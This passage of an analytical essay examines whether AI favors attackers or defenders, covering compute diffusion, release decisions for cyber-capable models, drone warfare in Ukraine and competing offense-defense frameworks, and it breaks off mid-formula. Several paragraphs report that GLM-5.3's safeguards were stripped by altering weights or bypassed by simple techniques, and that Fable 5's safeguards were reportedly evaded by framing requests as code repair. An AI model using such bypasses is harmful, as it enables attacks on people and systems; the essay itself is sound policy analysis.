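Early access exists only because some developers reach a capability before others. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the same developers tend to be first and why others keep catching up. In their model, the performance *p* of an AI system depends on the money *i* that its developer spends on computing power for training:

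p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time because chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations. Training a model to recognize images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

This progress has two effects. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect improves the performance available for a given budget, so the largest investors can develop new capabilities. If a capability costs $1 billion to train today and efficiency triples every year, a developer with $100 million can afford it in about two years, and one with $10 million in about four. By the time the $100 million developer can afford it, a leader spending $1 billion can train a capability that would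 have cost $10 billion at the start.

The lags measured in 2026 were much shorter than two years. If efficiency triples every year, a follower six months behind would have to spend more than half as much as the leader, unless it had another way to catch up. Published weights remove the cost of training for everyone except the developer. Users of GLM-5.3, for example, pay only to run it because Z.ai has already paid to train it. Pilz and colleagues describe publication as irreversible because the developer can no longer moderate or withdraw the model.

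They also think that leaders could use their advantage for defense, by finding vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Project Glasswing is a fairly direct attempt at this. In principle, the advantage could last even after an open-weight model catches up, because the leader should by then have a better model to offer defenders. But defenders benefit only if they receive that model and can repair the vulnerabilities it finds.

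Pilz and colleagues add that followers catch up where performance has a ceiling. This could help software defenders if, as Mozilla believes, a program contains a finite number of flaws that they can find. A defender who found all the flaws first would leave none for followers to exploit, at least until the next update added more. Pilz and colleagues warn that in other fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have so large an advantage that a better model does not protect anyone.

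### Spread it or restrict it

Whether a capability favors attackers or defenders matters most when the answer determines who may have it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that developers spread a technology with both civilian and military uses widely if it is "defense-dominant," and restrict it if it is offense-dominant and could cause a catastrophe. Misclassifying a technology under this rule could keep a useful tool from thousands of defenders or permanently give attackers a dangerous one.

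Hendrycks and colleagues judge that AI often favors offense. They write that software in critical infrastructure can go unpatched for years because the system must run without interruption, the developer has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. They contrast this with Chrome, whose frequent updates make it more resilient. But the same model can search both a power station's software and a browser's code for flaws. By their reasoning, it would be offense-dominant against the power station and perhaps defense-dominant for the browser.

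The best defense of their rule is its focus on "catastrophic" harm. A developer has to make one release decision for all of a model's uses. Z.ai, for example, could not publish GLM-5.3 for use on browsers only, and damage to a power grid might outweigh safer browsing for millions of people. Judging a model by its worst use is a reasonable way to handle risk, and it gives a clear answer for a model that can attack infrastructure. But a model that helped defenders in most cases could still fail, so the rule would no longer depend on whether the technology favors offense or defense overall.

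Whether a developer should withhold a model also depends on what other developers have released. Before August 2026, withholding a model as good as GLM-5.3 kept that capability from most attackers. Attackers can now download GLM-5.3, so withholding an equally capable model would barely hinder them, but it would deprive defenders who prefer an American supplier.

A developer who keeps the weights has a third option, which is to set different limits for different requests and users. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, Anthropic describes its public model Fable 5.1 and its restricted model Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 declines high-risk security requests or passes them to another Claude model, while vetted defenders get Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits.

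Published weights make this separation very hard to maintain. GLM-5.3 as released refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do, but its refusal rate fell to 6 percent after Anthropic's researchers altered the weights. Even with the weights unaltered, two simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 and 92 percent of the time, according to Tom's Hardware. Fasano and colleagues report that such attacks did not succeed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested.

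Sorting requests is difficult even for a developer with full control, because a request to repair code can look like a request to find flaws in it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. The order did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government seemed to have learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

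If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government treated a routine defensive task as evidence of danger. The company said that defenders do this every day and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. But a list of repairs also shows where the flaws are, so the same request can serve an attacker equally well. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 for anyone to download four days after the order, while American officials were restricting these two models. According to The Next Web, a voluntary White House program now reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones.

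### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of its most advanced new models so that safety and security measures could catch up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It is using part of that time to set up computing systems that better protect its weights from theft. A thief could run the model without safeguards or pass it on, which would defeat a restricted release.

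Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on how its developer builds and tests safeguards. He also expects the same systems to be among the best tools for defense. On this view, nobody can classify a model as offensive or defensive without considering its safeguards, and a pause gives the developer time to improve them. Anthropic intends to resume general release when its filters against misuse are good enough.

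techtrenches.dev objects that only Anthropic can decide when that is, and that no outsider saw the original training schedule or can confirm the delay. The newsletter also notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the announcement. These are fair reasons to doubt how much the pause costs the company. They do not show that better filters would be useless, since people who want to misuse a closed model have to get past them.

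However, the pause binds only Anthropic, which can still give new models to vetted organizations. This could lengthen those organizations' head start over attackers who rely on Anthropic's public models. The pause doesn't slow open-weight developers who can catch up by other means. If they stay four to seven months behind the best closed models, a pause longer than that could leave an ordinary company with public Claude models no better at finding flaws than the models attackers can download.

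## Autonomous drones: AI built into a weapon

Anyone can copy a published AI model, but a drone that carries the model can be in only one place at a time. The drone also costs money, has a limited range, and fights over ground that soldiers have to cross. Computer networks have no such ground, which is one reason the mobility and firepower criteria fit them poorly. If the lack of ground is the main reason, the criteria should work for drones.

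An autonomous weapon can search for targets or attack them without a person controlling each step. Autonomy is a matter of degree. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, counts land mines as very simple autonomous weapons. In the war in Ukraine, people still pilot many drones, and AI software guides some models during the last part of the flight.

### Why autonomy might help either side

Kallenborn's main argument for defense is that defensive weapons should be cheaper than offensive ones, so a defender can deploy more of them. A weapon that waits for the enemy does not have to travel, and its owner can design it for a known battlefield. He adds that unreliable machines may also favor defenders, who can more easily change the surroundings to confuse the machines.

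Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, reaches a similar conclusion based on detection. Attackers have to move, which produces signals that satellites, cameras and electronic sensors can pick up, while defenders can watch from prepared positions and give off no signal until they fire. Hammes thought a defender might launch hundreds or even thousands of loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, against each attacking brigade. He noted one exception, Azerbaijan's successful offensive against Armenia, where the attacker had modern weapons and ideas and the defender did not. Because of that disparity in power, the case is weak evidence of which side drones favor when both have them.

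The opposing argument is that cheap drones can overwhelm a defense by attacking in large numbers. Suppose an air defense can engage 100 drones in a night and shoots down 95% of those it engages. If the attacker sends 100 drones, five get through, but if it sends 200, 105 get through, which is 21 times as many. This is another case of Garfinkel and Dafoe's point that the balance can change with the amount each side spends. The defender can respond by buying enough interceptors to engage all 200, so that only ten get through. The advantage of attacking in large numbers therefore depends largely on whether an extra interceptor costs more than an extra attacking drone.

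Russia has reported a record 1,246 Ukrainian drones in one night, 462 of them flying toward Moscow, according to a headline in Vesti.bg's *Руската инвазия в Украйна съвсем се забави*. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that very fast, coordinated swarms might destroy local defenses, but he expects countermeasures to limit the attacker's gain, as jamming and netting have in Ukraine. He also thinks well-supplied defensive positions that use AI would become even harder to approach.

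### Movement near the front

Ukraine is an unusually good test because both sides have huge numbers of drones. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy says Ukraine will make 10 million in 2026, and Russia is likely to make more than 7 million, according to NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026).

Soldiers call the area that these drones watch and attack the kill zone. *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, a May 2026 report by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, estimates that the zone reached 15 to 25 kilometers from the front line. It adds that neither army could mass troops or heavy equipment within 30 kilometers of the front. Večernji list's *Ukrajinska 'zona smrti' se širi* reports that Ukrainian officials put the zone's depth at up to 50 kilometers in some places, compared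 with the 10 to 20 kilometers that Zelenskyy described in August 2025.

Taras Myshak, a spokesman for a Ukrainian brigade, told NPR about a group of soldiers who took four hours to walk one kilometer because they had to hide whenever they heard a drone. At that pace, crossing 15 kilometers takes 60 hours, while a person walking freely could do it in under four. If a soldier in the zone has a 1 percent chance of being hit in any given hour, the risk is about 4 percent for the faster crossing and 45 percent for the slower one. Hiding lowers the hourly risk, but the example shows how drones can add to an attacker's losses both by hitting soldiers and by keeping them in danger for longer.

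The same drones let defenders hold the line with very few soldiers. Rob Lee, an analyst who lives in Ukraine, told NPR that in many places Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile. They stay mostly underground and report Russian movements to drone operators farther back. At ten per mile, 7,000 soldiers could occupy the forward positions along the whole 700-mile front, though many more have to operate and supply the drones.

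Attacks have been correspondingly slow. *Russian Blood and Treasure*, a study by CSIS, another Washington think tank, found that Russia's main offensives up to mid-2026 advanced 50 to 90 meters a day. In the opening weeks of the 2022 invasion, armies advanced 3,000 to more than 7,000 meters a day. CSIS cites estimates that drones cause over 90 percent of Russian casualties.

Russia gained about 4,850 square kilometers in 2025 but only about 120 in the first ten months of 2026, according to ISW figures in a *Wall Street Journal* story that Hindustan Times republished as *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles*. AFP's *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November* reports that Russia gained just under 20 square kilometers in November, after two months of small net losses.

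The Ukrainian military counted 68,104 Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded in November 2026. Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026) reports ISW's calculation that Russia lost about 3,424 soldiers for every square kilometer gained. The casualty count comes from one of the warring armies, and the ratio overstates the losses involved in taking ground because it uses Russia's net gain. Russian troops captured or consolidated about 197 square kilometers that month while losing ground elsewhere. Dividing by that area gives about 350 casualties per square kilometer, which is still extremely high.

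Drones are only one cause of the slow advances. The front was already moving very slowly by 2023, when both sides had far fewer drones, and CSIS also credits minefields, fortifications and shelling. It blames poor Russian tactics and training for part of the losses. But incompetence can't explain the whole pattern, because Ukraine's largest counterattack in the first half of 2026 also averaged only about 90 meters a day. The two armies differ in skill but have similar weapons, so the conditions they share more likely explain why both advance so slowly.

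### Strikes behind the front

Drones that fly farther have helped attackers too. For months in 2025, Russian drones hit the roads that supplied Pokrovsk's Ukrainian defenders. ISW's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025) concludes that these strikes weakened the defense and let small groups of Russian infantry slip into the city. The help was limited, since Russia needed almost two years to advance about 50 kilometers and take Pokrovsk.

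In 2026 Ukraine did the same thing to Russia on a larger scale. By May Ukrainian drones were hitting trucks more than 160 kilometers behind the front. George Barros, an analyst at ISW, told the *Journal* that this campaign was the main reason for Russia's failure that year, because it left Russian troops short of ammunition and made them hard to reinforce.

Ukraine also used drones to prepare its own attacks. In Operation Vivaldi, which began in September near the town of Lyman, Ukrainian drones first cut Russian supply lines and then targeted Russian drone pilots as infantry and armor advanced. The corps commander said his troops had retaken about 280 square kilometers by mid-October. Barros took this as evidence that tanks can still maneuver despite heavy drone use if an army prepares well enough. The corps was one of Ukraine's best and had ample resources, so other units may not be able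 to repeat its success.

In an earlier, even faster success, Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometers in five days in February, largely because it had expanded its drone operations, according to CFR's *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*. Russian forces had unexpectedly lost access to the Starlink satellite service on February 1, which ISW considers a strong catalyst but not the main cause.

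Other drones fly hundreds of kilometers into Russia to hit targets with no direct connection to the battlefield. In June, Ukrainian strikes badly damaged a Moscow refinery that supplies up to 40 percent of the city's fuel. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* predicted it would stay offline for at least six months. CSIS finds that the long-range campaign has caused fuel shortages and disrupted supplies but has not crippled Russia's ability to fight.

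Marginal Revolution's *Do current trends in drone technology favor offense or defense?* (2024) had described this change two years earlier. People first thought of drones as defensive because Ukraine was using them to stop an invasion, but became less sure once Ukraine used them against refineries and warships. The post suggested that drones mainly make fixed assets more vulnerable. The fighting since then suggests that moving vehicles and soldiers are at least as vulnerable, while a few people in a well-hidden dugout are harder to hit.

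### Classifying a drone by its mission

For drones in Ukraine, the answers to the test's three questions differ by mission:

| Mission | Attacker's time to a decisive result | Cost of advancing | Tentative class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting troops and vehicles near the front | Longer | Much higher | Defensive |
| Cutting supply routes behind the front | Shorter at Pokrovsk and Lyman, longer for Russia in 2026 | Higher if the defender does it, lower if the attacker does | Neither |
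| Hitting refineries and factories | No decisive result so far | Little direct effect | Offensive if destroying assets counts, but not if only conquest does |
| Shooting down other drones | Shorter if it protects advancing troops | Lower for those troops | Depends on whom it protects |

The firepower criterion works well near the front because, as Brodie argued, defenders can shoot from shelter at attackers in the open. It would work less well if drones became good at finding and destroying dugouts, just as artillery helped attackers once it could suppress trenches.

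The mobility criterion also works poorly in Ukraine. Attack drones are fast, but their speed mostly helps the defender, who can send them wherever an assault begins. Kallenborn was right that cheap autonomous weapons could help defenders, but his reason fits mines better than drones, since the drones that stop Russian assaults have to fly to reach them. These drones combine mobility with firepower, so the two criteria conflict, as they did for nuclear missiles.

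Interceptor drones can help an attacker, even though they seem the most defensive kind because they only destroy other drones. ISW thinks Ukraine's growing use of them made it harder for Russian forces to repel armored attacks. Egypt's air defenses similarly helped its forces attack in 1973.

Even the classification of drones near the front as defensive applies to a long land war in which both armies have millions of them. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda apply Glaser and Kaufmann's version of the theory to a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan. They argue that drones could help Taiwan by increasing the attacker's losses and complicating its logistics, but only if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and adapt its doctrine.

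### Why the AI model has no class of its own

In 2026, Ukraine's attacks on Russian supply routes included strikes by the Hornet, a drone that costs roughly $6,000 and has a range of up to 150 kilometers. According to CSIS, the Hornet's AI analyzes live video, picks out targets, tells real vehicles from decoys and guides the final approach. Because the software runs on the drone, jamming the satellite link does not stop the attack. Russian military bloggers worried in May that Ukraine might fully automate the Hornet within 6 to 12 months, which suggests that it may still need people for much of its work.

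Ukraine also uses AI to help identify and destroy Russian drones. This task is very similar to the Hornet's because both require finding an object in a video image, following it and steering toward it. A developer who can train a model to recognize trucks can train it to recognize drones. The systems used against drones come from a different company than the Hornet, though, and CSIS does not establish that they run the same software.

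The mobility and firepower criteria are hard to apply to an AI model alone, because a file of trained parameters has no range, warhead or price until someone installs it in a machine and gives the machine a mission. The Hornet drone has all three, so an analyst can estimate its effect on an advancing army.

A simple example shows how much the choice of machine matters. Suppose a defender sends 100 attack drones at an advancing column, and the column has one interceptor for each of them. At first, interceptors and attack drones both hit their targets 40 percent of the time. A new model then raises the hit rate to 80 percent wherever it is installed:

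| Where the new model is installed | Attack drones that survive the interceptors | Hits on the column |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60 | 24 |
| Only in the attack drones | 60 | 48 |
| Only in the interceptors | 20 | 4 in every 10 survivors, or 8 |
| In both | 20 | 16 |

The same software improvement can double the column's losses or cut them by two thirds, depending on which kind of drone gets it. If both kinds get it, the column loses a third less than before, so the better model helps the advancing side in this case. But if the hit rate of both had risen from 10 to 40 percent, hits on the column would have increased from 9 to 24. Garfinkel and Dafoe described a similar reversal for software flaws.

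An analyst can therefore tentatively classify a short-range attack drone in this war as defensive. This classification applies to the drone and its mission, not to the AI model inside, because the same model might also guide an interceptor that supports an armored attack.

### Electricity and the submarine

In *Engines of power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe compare an earlier general-purpose technology, electricity, with the submarine, which navies adopted in the same period. They argue that a general-purpose technology affects armed forces through many applications, after a long delay, and partly through industry.

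Early observers expected electricity to produce a decisive weapon. In 1911, a magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up enemy ammunition stores. Electricity instead gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of guns. Searchlights helped guard harbors against surprise night attacks, while electrical range finders helped battleships fire accurately at long range. Whether electricity favored attack therefore depended on how it was used.

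These uses also spread slowly. The dynamo dates from 1866, but the British fleet did not have wireless until 1900. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. The submarine had one main use and spread much faster. The first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial fleets of them by 1913.

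Ding and Dafoe use Russia to show why industry matters. Russian submarines performed fairly well in the First World War because a small group of trained specialists could run them. But electrification needed electricians, factories and suppliers across the whole economy, which Russia lacked. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders. Electricity also increased factory output. American industry, which relied on electrically driven mass production, built more than 250,000 planes in the Second World War.

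Ding and Dafoe study which countries gain military power from a new technology, not whether it favors attack. Their comparison of AI to electricity still helps in choosing what to classify as offensive or defensive. A submarine has a range and a weapon, so the delegates at Geneva in 1932 could argue about whether it was offensive, though they never agreed. Electricity gave them no such machine to assess until someone used it to build a searchlight or a radio. An attack drone has a range and a weapon, as a submarine does, but the AI model that guides it is more like electricity.

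They also warn against paying too much attention to autonomous weapons, because they expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and planning. The war in Ukraine offers some evidence for this. ISW credits part of Ukraine's improvement in 2026 to better planning, helped by Delta, a program that combines drone video and other battlefield data into one picture. Such a picture can help defenders see an assault coming or help attackers find a weak point.

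Their timetable is more doubtful. They suggest that if AI follows electricity's path, it may not transform armed forces until around the 2050s. Yet Ukraine, which had almost no drone industry in 2022, was using AI-guided drones against Russian supply routes four years later. This doesn't rule out their timetable, because a few applications can arrive long before the rest. The British navy was already firing some guns electrically in the early 1870s, decades before electricity had changed most of what armed forces did.

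Both the delay and the role of industry make it harder to classify a general-purpose model as offensive or defensive. If most of its military uses do not exist yet, nobody can check which they favor. And a model that makes factories more productive will increase the output of both attack drones and interceptors.

### Whether an input can lean one way

A model with many uses may still tilt the offense-defense balance if most of those uses help the same side. Hammes's argument about detection supports this possibility. Much of what military AI does is recognize things in images and signals, and an army that has to move gives it more to recognize. If that holds for most uses, better recognition software would favor defenders overall, even though some of it is used in interceptors that protect attacking forces.

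The reply is right in principle, and it may well be right in fact for the land war in Ukraine in 2026. But the tilt depends on how much each use matters, as well as on how many uses favor each side. If seven uses each make an attack 1 percent more expensive and three each make it 5 percent cheaper, most uses favor the defender but the overall effect favors the attacker. Estimating the tilt therefore still requires classifying each system and then weighing its effect.

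The weights can also change quickly. ISW wrote that moving armored vehicles so close to Russia's drones was impossible in 2025, and Ukraine was doing it by March 2026. A 2025 estimate of the tilt would therefore have been out of date a year later. ISW also expects Russia to find countermeasures to Ukraine's new methods.

One offensive use of AI, if it ever worked, would matter more than all the drones that help defenders hold a front line. Kallenborn discusses the fear that networks of sensors and underwater drones might one day locate every submarine that carries nuclear missiles. An enemy that found them all might be able to destroy them in one strike and escape retaliation. Kallenborn doubts it would be so simple, because the enemy would have to manage a huge network and then hit every target it found.

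## Criteria proposed in place of mobility and firepower

The mobility and firepower criteria can classify a short-range attack drone in Ukraine but not the AI model that guides it. They work little better for software, where the side that benefits depends on how quickly owners install patches. Researchers have proposed several other criteria for judging whether a capability favors attackers or defenders. Finding software flaws and writing patches are a fair test of these proposals, because attackers and defenders both search for flaws, while patches mostly help defenders. A useful criterion should give a definite answer for each of these two capabilities, and the answers should probably differ.

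### Lists of arguments and factors

One alternative to a simple rule is to collect every consideration that might matter, as Andrew Lohn of CSET did in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. He found nine arguments in the literature for an attacker's advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defender's, and asked how AI might strengthen or weaken each.

| Arguments for a defender's advantage | Arguments for an attacker's advantage |
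|---|---|
| Defenders design the digital terrain | Attackers need only one success |
| Defenders can limit damage and recover | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders can watch their own networks | Attackers choose whom to strike |
| Defenders can supply their own computing power | Attackers choose their goals |
| Attackers must get through every layer | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders need reliable systems |
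| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalation | Defenders have systematic vulnerabilities |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Defenders have systemic vulnerabilities |

Lohn then reviewed 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, collected by Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis, and identified 44 effects he expects AI to have. He gives no overall verdict because, according to CSET's summary of the work, attackers and defenders have too many different goals, and too many ways to achieve them, for a single answer.

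His argument about computing power illustrates his method. A defender can run a large model on its own network to scan a gigabyte of software. An intruder doing the same would risk detection, either by running the model on the victim's machines or by sending the software out of the network. AI therefore seems to favor the defender inside a network. But anyone can search open-source code on their own computers, so the defender loses this advantage in much of the search for flaws.

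Lohn's answer for flaw-finding as a whole depends on how many flaws remain. According to common wisdom, the best attackers can breach any target given enough time, which suggests that expert AI attackers would often beat expert AI defenders. This would no longer hold if defenders found and fixed nearly every flaw, as in the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling argument. CSET's answer for patch writing, described earlier, is also conditional.

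Gipper complained in 2020 that the literature on the cyber balance suffers from "excessive nuance" and unproductive methods of assessment. The complaint applies to the CSET review, because having nine arguments on each side does not show that offense and defense are balanced, and two analysts could accept all 44 effects and still disagree about who gains. The review therefore works better as a checklist than as a criterion, though Lohn did not try to weigh the arguments and calls his evaluations preliminary.

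*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written by a much larger group of experts, also finds it uncertain whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more. It concludes that the outcome depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards for deployment. For example, operators of critical systems find it hard to adopt AI security tools because there is no standard way to assure their quality, while attackers can use whatever works. The report came out in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Events since then have strengthened the evidence that AI speeds up both attacks and the search for flaws, but have not settled which side gains more.

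*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) replaces the list of arguments with six factors. It considers an AI system's effect on society as a whole instead of on a pair of rival states, and treats most AI as neutral until people develop and use it in a particular way.

| Factor | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Raw capability potential | How many fields the system can work in, and how well it performs in each, before any safeguards |
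| Accessibility and control | Who may use the system as it stands, at what cost, and in how much detail they can direct it |
| Adaptability | How easily people can modify the system or transfer its abilities to another model |
| Proliferation, diffusion and release methods | How the developer distributes the system, and how easily others can build it into their products |
| Safeguards and mitigations | Technical limits on what the system will do, along with monitoring and audits |
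| Sociotechnical context | International tensions and the strength of regulation |

The factors affect one another. Tight access controls can limit a system's use for both attack and defense, however capable it is. Good safeguards can block offensive uses of even a very capable system, but they are easier to remove if the system is adaptable, as Anthropic's researchers showed by altering GLM-5.3.

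The framework cannot distinguish finding flaws from writing patches when one model does both. Its factors describe the model, its release and its surroundings, so the model gets much the same score whichever task it performs. The framework is better at comparing releases, such as those of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, which have similar abilities on some tests but differ greatly in access, adaptability and distribution.

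The factors that Corsi and colleagues propose rarely indicate which side benefits. In their disinformation example, broad abilities, deep expertise and easy modification can all help both the people producing disinformation and those trying to detect it. Their conclusion about which side is favored depends mostly on a separate claim, that attackers often have an inherent advantage because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. Slayton's account of Stuxnet is a good reason to doubt that this holds for every kind of cyberattack. Corsi and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers still have to develop measures for the factors.

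### Whether states could verify a limit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask when states can agree to limit a technology that has both civilian and military uses. Their answer depends on the technology's distinguishability and integration. For them, distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, whereas Jervis was concerned with telling defense from attack. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

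If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, states need closer inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is also used almost everywhere, those inspections could expose many unrelated military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" because states will not accept the inspections needed to make an agreement trustworthy.

Rockets show why the first variable matters. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because military missiles and civilian space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted inspections to tell them apart, but the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

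Satellites developed in the opposite direction. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They put cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and recent space technology in the dead zone, where states have reached almost no agreements. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they count as support for their theory because nobody can properly verify compliance. That is reasonable, but the theory then predicts either weak agreements or none, which makes it harder to refute. Five technologies are also a small sample, and governments probably had little reason to limit motor vehicles.

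They left electricity out of the 24 because it only supports other weapons. The same rule would probably exclude a general-purpose AI model. They still expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because its military uses would be hard to recognize and inspectors would need access to code that reveals much else. They suggest that states try to regulate behavior instead of capabilities, although states could then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

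This approach gives a definite answer for both test capabilities. States could not easily verify a limit on flaw-finding or patch writing, because the same model can do either for a bank's software or a defense ministry's. But this shows only that a treaty would be hard to enforce, which is irrelevant to patch writing because hardly anyone would want to ban it. A capability can help defenders a great deal even if limits on it are impossible to verify.

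### The claim that the balance rarely changes

Some participants in debates about AI risk hold a more radical view, that new technology rarely shifts the offense-defense balance for long because both sides gain from it. They point to three long records:

- Computing has become roughly ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet.
- The share of people killed in war each year varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but shows almost no long-term trend, even though armies went from swords to nuclear weapons.
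- The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable rise in biological attacks.

Their explanation is that attackers also have to defend. Invaders must hold the land they take, and hackers must secure their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier both helps and endangers its users.

War deaths are a poor measure of the offense-defense balance, however, because they depend heavily on how many losses a society will accept before it gives up. The First World War killed millions even though defenders had the advantage on the Western Front.

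Steady losses can also hide a large change in the balance, because people adjust to it. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on security and has two break-ins a year. Attackers then get better tools, and the company has to spend $3 million a year to keep the number of break-ins at two.

Encryption is a real example of a shift toward defense. In the Second World War, teams of experts could read some of their enemies' most important coded messages. Today, free software protects ordinary people's messages so well that attackers usually look for a way around the encryption instead of trying to break it. Without this change, people would have put much less of the economy online. That smaller internet might have lost about the same share of its value to attacks, so measuring losses this way would not show how much defenders gained from encryption.

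The explanation is also weak when the opponents are very unequal. A ransomware gang has a few computers to protect and can replace them, while a hospital has thousands and cannot shut down. The hospital therefore gains little from the gang also having to defend itself.

This view implies that neither test capability will shift the balance for long. That may be right over several decades, but a maintainer with hundreds of unpatched flaws needs to know who benefits this year, which cannot be determined from the long records.

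### Cyber persistence theory

Cyber persistence theory would replace offense-defense theory altogether for most of what states do in computer networks. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett set it out in their 2022 book, *Cyber Persistence Theory*. According to a review by Ward (2023), the book's stated aim is to influence policymakers.

Cyber persistence theory starts from the fact that networks connect everyone. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2020), in *Cyber Persistence Theory, Intelligence Contests and Strategic Competition*, argue that states are therefore in constant contact, with no peaceful interval between attacks. According to the theory, vulnerabilities are always present, so a state can protect itself only by persistently seizing the initiative, exploiting its rivals' vulnerabilities while reducing its own. Harknett and Goldman (2016), in *The Search for Cyber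 Fundamentals*, call this an "offense-persistent" environment. Ross, in an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, explains that defenders there can win engagements and even campaigns, but never decisively, because the attacks continue.

Fischerkeller and Harknett also expect states to keep their operations below the level of an armed attack, because a victim could legitimately answer such an attack with conventional weapons. They report that operations between states not already in a crisis or war have stayed below that level. A reviewer in War on the Rocks judged that the theory "does not flunk the Ukraine test thus far."

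This evidence cannot show that the theory is right about the cause. Erik Gartzke, Jon Lindsay and Joshua Rovner regard most cyber operations as intelligence work that depends on deception. They also expect restraint, because more damaging operations are harder to hide and more likely to provoke a serious investigation. Fischerkeller and Harknett acknowledge that both theories predict the same behavior.

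US Cyber Command adopted the theory's advice in 2018 under the name "persistent engagement." Its supporters expected rivals to learn the limits through repeated contact, which would make cyberspace more stable. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, find no obvious reduction in hostile activity after eight years. They add that nobody set criteria for deciding whether the policy had worked, so its supporters can always call for more of it. One of the steepest declines they know of was in Chinese theft of commercial secrets, and it followed years of American political pressure rather than a military operation.

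Hostile activity might have been even worse without the policy. Healey and Snyder accept that some successes may be secret and that the theory has described recent cyber conflict fairly well. Their objection therefore applies more strongly to the promise of stability than to the description of constant contact.

Leatherman (2024), in *Is Offense-Defense Theory Still Relevant in Cyberspace?*, recommends persistence theory for competition below the threshold of armed conflict and offense-defense theory above it. This division is sensible for states, but it leaves out criminals, who can do a great deal of damage and have no reason to care about that threshold.

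Under persistence theory, a state should continually find flaws and write patches, but the theory does not predict whether faster tools will help the state or its rivals. It also conflicts with Mozilla's view that defenders can find every flaw in a program. If they can, defense of that program would be close to decisive.

### Mobility and firepower in translated form

None of these proposals replaces a quick rule with a better quick rule. That is a reason to see whether the old pair can survive in a form that does not depend on soldiers or open ground. The original mobility criterion was about attackers who act before the defender can react, and the original firepower criterion was about what an advance costs. Both ideas apply to an intrusion:

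- **Mobility** becomes the attacker's time to achieve an effect, compared with the defender's time to respond.
- **Firepower** becomes the cost that the defender imposes on each further step of an intrusion.

Both proposed criteria have some support in the literature. Huntley and Shives describe an image of cyberspace in which distance is a matter of time instead of space. Lohn writes that when defenders try to delay intruders long enough to catch them, the outcome depends on whether AI speeds up detection more than it speeds up the intruder. On firepower, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (October update) notes that an attack commonly takes several actions, each of which gives the defender a chance to detect the attacker.

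The translated mobility criterion is a race. Suppose an attacker needs T hours to steal a company's data, and the defender is equally likely to respond at any moment, with an average response time of R hours. The attacker's chance of finishing first is:

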